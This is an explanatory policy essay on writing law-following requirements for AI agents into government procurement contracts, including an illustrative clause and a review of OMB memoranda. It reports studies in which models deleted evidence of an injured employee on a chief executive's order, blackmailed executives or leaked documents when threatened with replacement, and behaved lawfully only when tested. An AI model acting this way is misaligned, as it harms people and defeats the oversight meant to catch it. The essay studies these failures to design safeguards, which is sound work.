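# Government Procurement Rules as a Way to Require Law-Following AI Agents

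## Public purchasing and AI agents that obey the law

Government procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies from private suppliers. Public buyers write much of the contract, and governments have long used that position to ask for more than the product, such as decent wages for the supplier's workers or software that blind employees can use. A recent proposal would add a condition on AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The supplier would have to deliver an agent that refuses to break the law, even when the official in charge of it orders it to. The open questions are whether a purchasing rule can secure such agents for the government and whether private customers would then get them too.

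*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) simulated a mid-sized company whose purchasing bot had to order toner cartridges. In one version, the bot's standing instructions noted that a state environmental regulation now required purchases over $1,000 to go to vendors certified under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and delivered in two days but had no certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and took a week. A manager then pressed the bot to save money. The bot could follow the regulation and cost the company another $2,400, or follow the manager and put the company in breach. Both outcomes occurred among the twelve language models tested.

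### Law-following agents and henchmen

Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from legal scholarship. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define an AI agent as a system that can do any computer task a person can, as well as an expert. They were describing what AI companies hoped to build, and they concede that the definition is too demanding for a statute, since an agent that can do most of an expert's computer work would raise most of the same problems. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the definition illustrative and expect policymakers to need a broader one. A purchasing rule would certainly need one, because the toner bot, which only picks vendors, falls far outside the 2025 definition. A broader definition, more useful for procurement, is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking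 actions through software, with limited step-by-step human direction.

A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse unlawful orders and to avoid unlawful means of carrying out lowful ones.

The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. An official who tells an agent to investigate a suspected fraud has given a lawful order. If the agent hacks into the suspect's phone without a warrant to carry it out, the agent does not meet the definition, even though nobody told it to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about obedience to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They do not require perfect obedience to every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk where the law is unclear. Within those bounds, the agent stays loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*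 (2026) offers corporate officers as the human model, because their duty to obey the law overrides their other duties.

Like a law-following agent, an "AI henchman" is loyal to its principal, but it considers the law only to the extent that breaking it could harm the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the whole shipment at risk. In the toner case, a henchman would weigh the $2,400 saving against the likely fine and the chance of an audit. Where audits are frequent and fines are high, it would buy from the certified vendor and look just like a law-following agent. When nobody is likely to find out, only the law-following agent would still buy from that vendor.

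Ordinary commercial models do not reliably refuse unlawful orders either. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put sixteen models in charge of monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and messages a colleague that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent to delete the employee's messages. Over ten runs per model, seven models carried out the order every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was among the seven, while its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. The study used a single scenario, with a prompt that stressed profit and obedience to the chief executive, so it does not show how often agents would behave this way in a real office. But every model received the same prompt, so the differences in behaviour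 came from the models.

### Why the argument starts with government

When a private company's agent causes harm, the victim can often sue the company, and a regulator can fine it. These remedies are weaker against a government. Immunity doctrines bar many suits against the state and its officials, and when a suit against an official succeeds, the public employer usually pays.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes a daily medicine for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's note that tells the pharmacy to stop the doses. The state itself is immune, but the prisoner can sue the warden personally under section 1983, the federal statute that allows suits against state officials who violate constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent forges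 the note instead, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. With no liable official, the state has no damages to cover. The medical staff are not liable either, because they acted on a forged note, so the prisoner cannot sue anyone for the permanent damage to his eyesight.

The hand-picked facts assume a state with almost complete immunity, and a legislature could close the gap by allowing suits against the government for what its agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a federal version of that reform. Their other argument would hold even if it passed. A human official who obeys an unlawful order could lose their liberty, career or reputation, and many officials also have a conscience. A henchman has only its principal's legal exposure to consider, which is small if the principal is a senior official with good reason to expect immunity or a pardon. Anyone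 who wants to misuse the state today also needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse. Replacing enough of them with henchmen would remove that obstacle.

A government could avoid all this by not using agents. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it should, partly because citizens would miss out on better services, officials may need AI to oversee the AI systems of private firms, and rival states will use agents anyway. Competition with those states could also lead a government to skip the law-following requirement, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that slower adoption is perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal.

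The case is much less settled for private users. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes no strong position on how to regulate agents under private control, where police and civil courts can do much of the enforcement. Scholars at the 2025 workshop were split. Some thought that rules adapted from employers' liability would give companies enough reason to comply. Others pointed out that most companies will insure against such claims, and that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity practices. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human staff, though participants in a workshop on law-following AI are not a neutral sample.

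### Who would pay for an agent that refuses

Some law-following agents will reach the market without any public requirement. Most people do not want an agent that hurts others on their behalf, and by 2025 leading AI companies had begun to instruct their systems to obey the law. But there is reason to expect too few of these agents, or ones that stop refusing under pressure, because the agent refuses orders from the customer who pays for it, while the people it protects usually have no part in the sale. O'Keefe and colleagues describe each such constraint as "a tax on the principal's goals". In the toner case the tax is $2,400 on one order. It also falls on honest customers, because an agent that watches for illegality will sometimes refuse a legal request.

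Companies will pay for AI agents that keep them out of court, but such agents need only be careful to avoid penalties, which is less than following the law. An AI henchman would meet this demand, because it avoids the violations that are likely to cost its owner money and commits the rest.

A government agency that buys a law-following agent gets a tool that will sometimes refuse the agency's own orders, so the office with the budget may not want one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that Congress attach the requirement to the money agencies use to buy and run agents. Before deploying an agent, an agency would have to show, by a specified method of evaluation, that the agent is law-following. This condition would bind the agency, which would still have to pass it on to its vendors by contract to get a compliant product.

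Recent US policy has favored fewer refusals by AI models. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, a memorandum directs the Defense Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On its face, this covers only lawful uses, so an agent could refuse every unlawful order and still comply, but the memorandum does not require it to refuse them.

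### How a public purchase works

Procedures vary by country and purchase size, but a competitive public purchase usually follows the same course. An agency that wants an AI agent to screen benefit claims, for example, first publishes a solicitation, the document that states its requirements and invites offers. A law-following requirement belongs in the solicitation because vendors base their prices on it, and an agency that adds a major condition later may have to renegotiate or run the competition again.

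Vendors reply with offers that describe the product, state the price and include any evidence the agency requested. That evidence could include results from tests of how the AI agent responds to unlawful orders. The agency compares the offers against its published criteria and makes the award. Losing vendors can often challenge an award that departs from those criteria, so the agency cannot quietly ignore a published requirement.

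The resulting contract contains standard clauses that regulations prescribe and others that the agency drafts for that purchase. During performance, the vendor delivers, and the agency inspects, accepts and pays. Little remains to be done after that if the agency bought office furniture, but the vendor of an AI agent may replace the underlying model several times during the contract, so the agent screening claims a year later may not be the one that passed inspection.

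If a vendor breaches the contract, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages, and in serious cases the government can exclude the vendor from future work. These remedies generally belong to the buyer, which works well enough when an AI agent breaks the law against the agency's wishes. But when the AI agent breaks the law because an official ordered it to, the buyer entitled to complain is also the one that gave the order. Someone other than the user, such as an inspector general or an outside auditor, therefore needs to monitor compliance with a law-following clause.

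Two further contract terms matter for AI because the company that signs the contract often did not build the model. The first is flowdown, which requires the main contractor to impose a clause on its subcontractors. Without it, a promise of lawful behaviour may bind only a reseller that has no control over how the developer trains the system. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government, has proposed an AI clause that addresses the same problem differently. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the clause makes the contractor responsible for an AI provider's compliance even though the provider is not a party to the contract. The contractor may have little leverage to secure that compliance because, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, its relationship with the provider can rest on a click-through agreement that the provider will not negotiate.

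The other device is an order of precedence, which determines whether a government clause or the vendor's commercial terms apply when the two conflict. Vendors publish usage policies that may forbid things the law allows. As Baker Botts reads it, the GSA proposal ranks the government's clause above such policies and gives the government a licence for any lawful purpose. An order of precedence could also support a law-following requirement by overriding weaker commercial terms. But changing which text governs does not change a model's trained tendency to refuse or obey. For that, the vendor must change the model or the software around it.

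### Four links and two aims

The claim that purchasing rules could bring about law-following agents across the market depends on four links:

1. A government can write the requirement in terms that a vendor can build to and a court can apply.
2. The buyer can check whether an agent meets the requirement, and enforce it when the agent does not.
3. The buyer may lawfully impose it.
4. Vendors will extend it to their commercial products.

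The government has the least control over the fourth link, spillover, which is the effect of a purchasing requirement on products for private customers. Spillover depends on vendors' incentives, including how much of their revenue comes from government. A vendor could satisfy the first three links with a government edition, configured or trained separately for public customers, and keep selling the old product to everyone else.

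If the aim is lawful agents inside government, three links are enough, and the arguments about immunity and obedient staff support that aim directly. They give much less support to a market-wide floor, a minimum standard that nearly all products meet, including those that no government buys. The case for a floor rests on the weaker argument about private users and on the size of the public buyer. California is already trying to influence the market through its purchasing, though for AI standards more generally. The Government Contractor, a trade publication, describes a recent state order as using procurement policy as a regulatory tool, and notes that California is one of the world's largest purchasers of technology services. But even a buyer of that size has no contract with a developer that never sells to the state, and that developer could keep selling agents that will break the law for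 their users.

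## What a law-following contract clause would have to say

A contract that says only that an AI agent must "follow the law" gives little guidance to the vendor building the agent or to a court applying the contract. The drafter has to specify which laws count, how sure the agent must be before it refuses, what it does after refusing, and who can overrule it. The drafter also has to distinguish this requirement from two other terms that mention the law but require something different.

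### Three terms that sound alike

Government contracts usually require the contractor to obey the law, but this requirement covers the company's own conduct, such as how it treats its workers and handles data. Suppose an agency official orders the company's AI agent to do something illegal and the agent does it. The agency has broken the law, but the company may not have breached its contract, because it did not give the order.

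An any-lawful-use term lets the government use an AI system for every lawful purpose, even those the vendor's usage policy prohibits. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 required the department to put such a term into all its contracts within 180 days, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). An official who uses the system unlawfully goes beyond what the term permits, but the term does not require the system to refuse.

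A law-following term requires the agent itself to refuse unlawful orders. It is the only one of the three terms that the vendor must meet through the product's design.

A contract can contain both an any-lawful-use term and a law-following term. The first entitles the government to give the agent any lawful instruction, and the second requires the agent to refuse any unlawful one. An agent that could always tell lawful instructions from unlawful ones would satisfy both terms. They conflict only when the agency considers an instruction lawful and the agent does not. The dispute in practice is therefore over who judges lawfulness, and most of the drafting choices concern that question.

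### What the original proposal says about implementation

In Part V of their 2025 Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents, and they offer a sample rule for each group. A developer would have to take reasonable care that its agent is law-following. Nobody could knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, with some exceptions. A deployer would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and a user would be liable for knowingly using one that is not law-following.

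A legislature could enforce these duties after harm occurs, through damages and civil penalties, or before deployment, through testing. O'Keefe and colleagues would not rely on damages and penalties alone, because a capable agent's illegal acts may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, a company may have too little money to pay, and immunity protects the government. For high-stakes government roles, they would therefore require an agent to reach a minimum score in an evaluation before deployment. For private companies, one lighter option is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

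Part V also has some less conventional ideas. Courts could set aside a regulatory order that an AI henchman issued. The government's agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a digital ID attesting to its performance on law-following tests. Manufacturers could build AI chips that run only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to run its agents on those chips.

Part V does not discuss procurement. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan get closer when they propose attaching a condition to agencies' AI funding, but they leave "law-following" to be defined later. An agency can still use some of Part V in a purchase, by making the minimum score a condition for accepting delivery and turning the disclosure duty into a question in the solicitation.

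The sample rule for developers also raises a choice that every contract drafter will face. A vendor can promise that the agent will refuse, or promise only to take reasonable care to make it refuse. Vendors will prefer the promise of reasonable care. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the GSA accepted that kind of promise for accuracy in the AI clause it has now issued, which requires "reasonable efforts" from contractors.

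### Which laws count

The simplest wording, "all applicable law", is probably too broad. O'Keefe and colleagues put core constitutional and criminal law first, since it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel strongly that agents should follow the law when they carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration, but much less strongly about an agent that designs leaflets for national parks. A drafter can therefore narrow the clause by listing laws, tasks, or both.

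A list for a federal benefits agency might include section 242 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for an official to wilfully deprive someone of constitutional rights. But "wilfully" describes a state of mind, which an AI agent may not have. More basically, the law places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so at present it cannot break the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. They want legislation that gives AI agents legal duties without legal rights.

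Even without that legislation, a contract can define a violation as any action by the agent that would break the law if a human official took it with the same information. This wording also avoids most of the argument about machine minds, because the court considers a hypothetical official who had the agent's information.

The clause must also say which version of the law applies. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* describes this problem in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant the law as it stood at the time of the contract, but the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules itself. Fixing the applicable law at signing would stop the buyer from loosening the standard, but the agent would also have to follow statutes that were later repealed. It seems better to apply current law and state that an agency's internal directives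 cannot make lawful what a listed law forbids.

### How sure the agent must be

An agent that refuses instructions at the slightest doubt about their legality will be useless, but one that refuses only when certain will carry out many illegal orders. How likely illegality must be before the agent refuses should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is illegal, *H* the harm if the agent carries out an illegal instruction, and *C* the harm if it refuses a legal one. Refusing does less expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If illegally cutting off someone's benefits does nine times as much harm as refusing a legal instruction to do so, the agent should refuse whenever the chance of illegality is above 10%.

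For other uses, *C* is much larger. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allies who rely on it. The drafter should set the values of *H* and *C* in advance, because an agent that weighs the benefits of lawbreaking on its own starts to resemble a henchman.

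The formula also needs a sensible estimate of *p*, which the agent could make in at least two ways. It could read the statutes and cases and form its own view, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might then arrive at radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could also predict how a court would rule. That ties the agent to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

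An agent might also correctly predict that its principal would win because the evidence will disappear, a judge will take a bribe or the president will grant a pardon. None of this makes the action legal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent to a federal judge who has to predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. The judge may not base that prediction on how easy a member of that court is to bribe, and the agent's predictions need the same limit.

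Contract lawyers rarely write probabilities into clauses, so a practical clause would use two standards stated in words, "clearly illegal" and "open to reasonable doubt", and attach a different response to each. A test designer could then ask several lawyers to label sample instructions and treat only the ones they agree on as clear.

### What happens after a refusal, and who can override it

An official can easily get around a bare refusal by rephrasing the order or giving it to another system. If the agent explains its reason, an honest official can correct the order or supply a missing fact, such as that a warrant exists. If the agent refers the matter to a lawyer, someone with authority can resolve the doubt. The workshop proceedings say that an agent should consult human lawyers in some situations, but consulting them on every legal question would greatly reduce its efficiency.

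Reporting an order goes further than refusing it. An agent that contacts the police or the press on its own could misread a lawful order, then accuse an innocent official and leak confidential records. A log that an inspector general can read is less risky. Hernandez Delgado (2025) adds in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that auditors could later use records of refusals directly.

If the ordinary user can override a refusal, the clause achieves very little. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn of hidden overrides, such as a secret phrase that switches off the agent's legal constraints. Yet if nobody can override the agent, its mistakes stand. The clause could instead let a legal officer settle doubtful cases but give nobody the power to make the agent do something clearly illegal. An official who thinks the agent has wrongly classed an action as clearly illegal can still perform it personally and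 answer for it.

In the US executive branch, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the whole branch, so the legal officer's interpretation may not be final. This power is usually delegated to the attorney general and then to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse to follow such an interpretation.

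If every government AI agent obeyed the latest court ruling, a single district judge could change the behaviour of them all at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges should hear these disputes first.

### When laws conflict

Suppose a US agency tells its AI agent to copy personal records from a server in Ireland. American law may permit the copying while European data protection law forbids it. Hernandez Delgado criticises the law-following proposal for treating the law as a stable standard when legal regimes can contradict each other, as they may here.

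A clause that lists only American law would let the agent proceed even when its action broke foreign law. One that covers the law of every country involved would let a foreign legislature, including a repressive one, block a US agency's work. A reasonable compromise is to make the buyer's law the standard and refer conflicts with foreign law to the legal officer as doubtful cases. Conflicts within one country are easier to resolve because the legal system already ranks its own rules. In the United States, the Constitution prevails over statutes, and valid federal law prevails over state law.

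### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration and comes from no existing contract or statute.

> (a) The Contractor shall deliver an AI agent that refuses to take any action that would clearly violate a Listed Law if a human official took it with the same information, whether the agent was instructed to take that action or would be using it to carry out another instruction. No one may override this refusal. (b) If there is reasonable doubt about whether an action is lawful under a Listed Law, or if a Listed Law conflicts with the law of another country, the agent shall pause, explain the doubt to the user and refer the question to the Agency's Legal Officer. The agent shall proceed only if the Legal Officer confirms in writing that the action is lawful. (c) The agent shall record every refusal, referral and confirmation in a log that the Inspector General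 can read and the user cannot alter. (d) The Listed Laws are the Constitution, federal criminal law and the statutes in Schedule 1, as they stand when the agent acts. An agency directive cannot make lawful what a Listed Law forbids.

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI agent to process benefit claims, and a manager gives the agent three instructions. The first is to reject the claims of everyone who attended a protest against the agency. This is clearly illegal because it punishes people for constitutionally protected speech.

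The second is to buy the claimants' phone location records from a data broker, without a warrant, and check whether they live where they say they do. Lawyers disagree about how far constitutional limits on searches apply to data the government buys.

The third is to send final denials without human review. Assume the benefit statute allows this but the vendor's usage policy requires a person to approve every denial.

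| Instruction | The contractor must obey the law | The government may use the system for any lawful purpose | The agent must refuse unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject protesters' claims (clearly illegal) | The agent has no duty to refuse | The government has no right to this use, but the agent has no duty to refuse | The agent refuses and logs the order |
| Buy location records (doubtful) | The agent has no duty to refuse | The government may proceed if the use is lawful, and will usually judge that itself | The agent pauses and refers the question to the Legal Officer |
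| Deny claims without review (lawful, but against vendor policy) | The vendor's policy still applies | The government may proceed despite the policy | The agent has no duty to refuse, and the vendor's policy still applies |

The clause requires the agent to follow the law but does not override the vendor's additional rules, so the vendor may still block the denials in the third instruction. If the contract also contains an any-lawful-use term, the government can insist on the denials. An agent under both terms would refuse the first instruction, refer the second and carry out the third.

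Two details of wording could undermine this arrangement. Paragraph (b) makes the agent pause over some instructions that turn out to be lawful, so the any-lawful-use term should say that a short delay for legal review is not a breach. The drafter also has to check for terms that forbid refusals. The GSA's first draft, from March 2026, barred refusals based on the vendor's "discretionary policies", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. That wording would bar the agent from refusing the third instruction but arguably not the first, because the contract itself requires the first refusal and leaves the vendor no discretion.

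### Who decides what is lawful

If the contract had only an any-lawful-use term, the agency would probably reach its own conclusion about the location records and go ahead, and the manager might never ask a lawyer. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that whoever writes the operating rules decides what "lawful" means under pressure. According to Lawfare, once the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" as the starting point for negotiations, anyone who wants oversight has to justify it. Under paragraph (b), the manager has to get a written opinion before the agency goes ahead, and the inspector general can read it.

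The clause, however, would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance in the United States and on autonomous weapons. Like the rule on human review in the third instruction, those bans come from company policy and apply even to lawful uses. A law-following agent would refuse unlawful surveillance but carry out any surveillance the law allows, which could be a great deal. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on readers who studied national security law, concludes that current laws against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes in practice.

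### Whether vendors can build such an agent

Hernandez Delgado, an independent researcher, accepts most of the legal side of the proposal. She finds precedents for bodies that bear duties without being legal persons, such as Spanish investment funds, which a court can fine in their own name. But she has doubts about the technology. She expects "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to behave lawfully when someone is testing it and stops when oversight weakens.

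Her main evidence is a set of experiments, published by Anthropic in 2025, that placed 16 leading models in simulated companies. The models were given harmless business goals, then either threatened with replacement or put in a situation where the company's goals conflicted with theirs. Every major model did something harmful in some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Direct instructions not to do these things made them less common but did not stop them, and some models acknowledged the rule in their reasoning before breaking it. The scenarios were artificial and built to provoke misconduct, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would break the law in an ordinary office. But a law-following clause is meant for situations where an agent is under pressure, and explicit prohibitions often failed in such situations in these tests.

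She also cites a later study that compared how 25 models behaved under evaluation and in apparent deployment. Five showed a measurable gap. A buyer who runs a single test before accepting delivery could not tell whether its agent was one of the five.

Her other criticism concerns the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Suppose the benefits agency must notify a claimant in writing before it stops payments. An AI agent told to cut spending might post the notice to an address it knows is out of date. To see why this is wrong, the agent has to understand what the notice is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this already takes the moral and social judgement that the law was supposed to replace. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a related prediction that an AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally" would produce novel hacks, including some that humans could not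 understand.

The reply on letter and spirit is only partly convincing. Courts routinely read statutes in light of their purpose, and a clause can ask the agent to apply a law as a court would. That gives the agent more guidance than an instruction to be ethical, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* still lists obedience to both letter and spirit as an open question in the field.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that they will. *Superintelligence and Law* calls it "a tall order" to build agents that see themselves as bound by a legal duty. A contract can instead require only that the agent act like an official who accepts the law as binding, regardless of what is going on inside it.

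Contracts also routinely cover imperfect products, by setting how often a product may fail and what happens when it does. Hernandez Delgado herself notes that the legal system is built on the expectation that people will break the law and has provisions for when they do. A contract could easily include her remedies: a benchmark that tests refusals in long conversations and under adversarial pressure and also counts wrongful refusals, new tests after every material update, monitoring during use, and a power to restrict or shut down the agent. She also suggests training on examples of lawful AI systems so that legality becomes part of the model's self-image, but admits that this idea has not been meaningfully tested.

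A vendor should not be able to meet the clause just by adding a rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user speaks. Okamoto and colleagues found that this was not enough on its own to produce a compliant agent. Even with better training and repeated tests, a clause will probably work better against routine illegality than against a rare, well-hidden failure in a high-stakes case. Such a failure would do the most damage, and it may not show up in the tests.

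### The danger of over-strict compliance

Participants in several discussions at the 2025 workshop asked what happens if agents instead follow the law too well. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators also write some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. The workshop proceedings give the example of European data protection law, where complete automated monitoring could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce and that legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively.

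A benefits agency could run into the same problem. Suppose a regulation requires the agency to reject late forms, but caseworkers have always accepted a form that arrives a day late from someone in hospital. An agent bound by "all applicable law" would reject the form, leaving the claimant worse off than under the caseworkers' practice.

The narrow list in paragraph (d) is the best answer to this. The Constitution and the criminal law mostly protect people from serious abuse, and an agent that follows them strictly will seldom have to penalize someone for filing a form late. A drafter who adds statutes to the schedule should prefer those that limit what the agency may do to people over those that limit what people may claim from the agency. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent reads a statute by its words or by its purpose, and every copy the vendor sells will follow that decision.

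Strict agents may also break one law while enforcing another. The workshop proceedings give the example of an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime and therefore refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. If the schedule included a rule against discrimination, this refusal would breach the contract, but the agency would still have to detect it, probably by comparing logs for different groups of users.

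### Taking legal judgement away from officials

Officials are accountable to courts, legislatures and, indirectly, voters, but an AI agent trained by a private company is not. If the agent refuses an order that an official correctly believes is lawful, the company's reading of the law has in effect replaced the government's.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan answer that public servants should already refuse illegal orders, and that the law protects those who do. Few people would say that a police officer who declines to conduct an illegal search has taken over the judge's job. When an AI agent refuses, the official is still free to act personally, and a court can hold the official responsible for that decision. Under the illustrative clause, the agent has the final say only over whether it takes part in clearly illegal acts, and a human lawyer decides the doubtful cases.

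The comparison with a police officer fails on scale. When one officer misreads the law, a colleague may correct the mistake, but a vendor that updates its model can change overnight how every AI agent in an agency interprets a statute, without a vote, an order or a court ruling. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring notice of such changes and time for its lawyers to test the new version before it goes into use.

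Giving government lawyers more control also creates a risk. The Legal Officer works for the agency, so a minister or president who wants to misuse the agents can try to appoint someone who will confirm anything in writing. Paragraph (b) would then stop very little. The agent would still refuse clearly illegal orders under paragraph (a), and the log would still show who approved the others, but the log helps only if the inspector general is independent enough to act on it.

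## White House memoranda on how US agencies use and buy AI

Most of the White House rules in force cover how agencies manage the risks of AI and what they write into contracts about data and testing. A December 2025 memorandum also sets a standard for how the models that agencies buy should answer questions. This makes it the closest precedent for a law-following requirement, but no White House memorandum requires an AI agent to refuse an unlawful order.

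### What an OMB memorandum can do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, partly by sending memoranda to agency heads. These memoranda bind the agencies, but a vendor has to meet an OMB requirement only once an agency has put it in the vendor's contract. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, creates no rights for the public, so someone whose benefits an AI agent wrongly stopped probably could not sue under it.

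A new administration can replace these memoranda without going to Congress. In 2024 the Biden administration issued M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. In April 2025 the Trump administration rescinded both and issued M-25-21 on use and M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), on buying. The new memoranda kept much of the substance of the old ones. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, M-25-21 merged the Biden categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one but kept the testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers.

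### Lawful use under Executive Order 13960

Both current memoranda build on Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order lists nine principles for AI in government, one of which requires agencies to design, develop, acquire and use AI consistently with the Constitution and other applicable law.

The duty falls on the agency. If an AI agent obeys a manager's instruction to reject protesters' claims, the agency has violated the principle, but the executive order does not require the AI agent to refuse.

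The principle also covers acquisition, but it seems unlikely to bar an agency from buying an agent that obeys illegal orders, though a lawyer might argue that it does. Agencies lawfully buy cars that can exceed the speed limit and rely on their drivers to obey it. An agent can replace the person relied on to obey the law, which is a good reason to want a separate requirement, but the order does not contain one.

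An agency can still use the principle when it plans a purchase, because M-25-22 requires the planning team to identify risks to the agency's compliance with the nine principles. An agent that would carry out illegal orders poses such a risk, so the team could record the risk and ask vendors about it.

### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

M-25-21 concentrates on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A system can still be high-impact if a person approves each decision. OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding who is eligible for benefits, identifying criminal suspects and limiting the reach of protected speech. An official who thinks a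 listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Agencies have some discretion in interpreting "principal basis". OMB's list includes screening job applicants, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. A benefits agency could similarly argue that its agent is not high-impact because it only prepares files for a caseworker.

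Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deploying a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system checks the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. The agency must also take feedback from users and the public and, when appropriate, offer human review and an appeal to people harmed by a decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any system that does not comply.

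The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver where the law allows. OMB exempts small, short pilots from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

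A waiver on the same terms would be dangerous in a rule requiring AI agents to follow the law. An official who wants an agent to do something illegal will often claim that its refusals impede critical operations. Reporting the waiver to OMB would be a limited safeguard, because OMB answers to the same president as the agency.

If the manager in the benefits agency orders the agent to reject protesters' claims, M-25-21's safeguards apply mainly after the claims are rejected. The agency should monitor for violations of civil rights law, and a rejected claimant may get a human review, but the reviewer may work for the manager who gave the order. The instruction closest to a refusal requirement is to include, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. An agency could build refusals into that fail-safe, but M-25-21 does not require it to.

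OMB recognizes that AI can put the lawfulness of a decision at risk. It also warns about a system that "silently declines to take an action", which supports requiring an agent to explain and log its refusals.

### What M-25-22 asks of a vendor

M-25-22 covers every stage of a purchase. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text.

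An agency that wants an AI agent to process benefit claims would start by having staff from fields such as law, privacy and cybersecurity work together to list the risks and judge whether the use is likely to be high-impact. During market research, the agency should then ask vendors to demonstrate their products in conditions close to real use. OMB strongly encourages agencies to describe the results they want instead of prescribing a method. A law-following requirement could easily be written this way, for example as a maximum rate at which the agent carries out clearly illegal test orders.

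The agency should tell vendors in the solicitation whether it expects a high-impact use and what documents they must provide for the impact assessment. It also has to include terms on intellectual property and the "lawful use of government data". Here "lawful" refers to how the parties handle data, not to which orders the agent obeys.

Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the offered systems as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep testing during use, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. The agency must use test data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to see. Hidden test data would suit tests of how an agent responds to unlawful orders, because a vendor that knows the test cases can train the agent to pass them. For high-impact uses, the contract must also ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21.

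Other terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before they deploy a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. It also suggests requiring vendors to correct "behavior defined as unacceptable".

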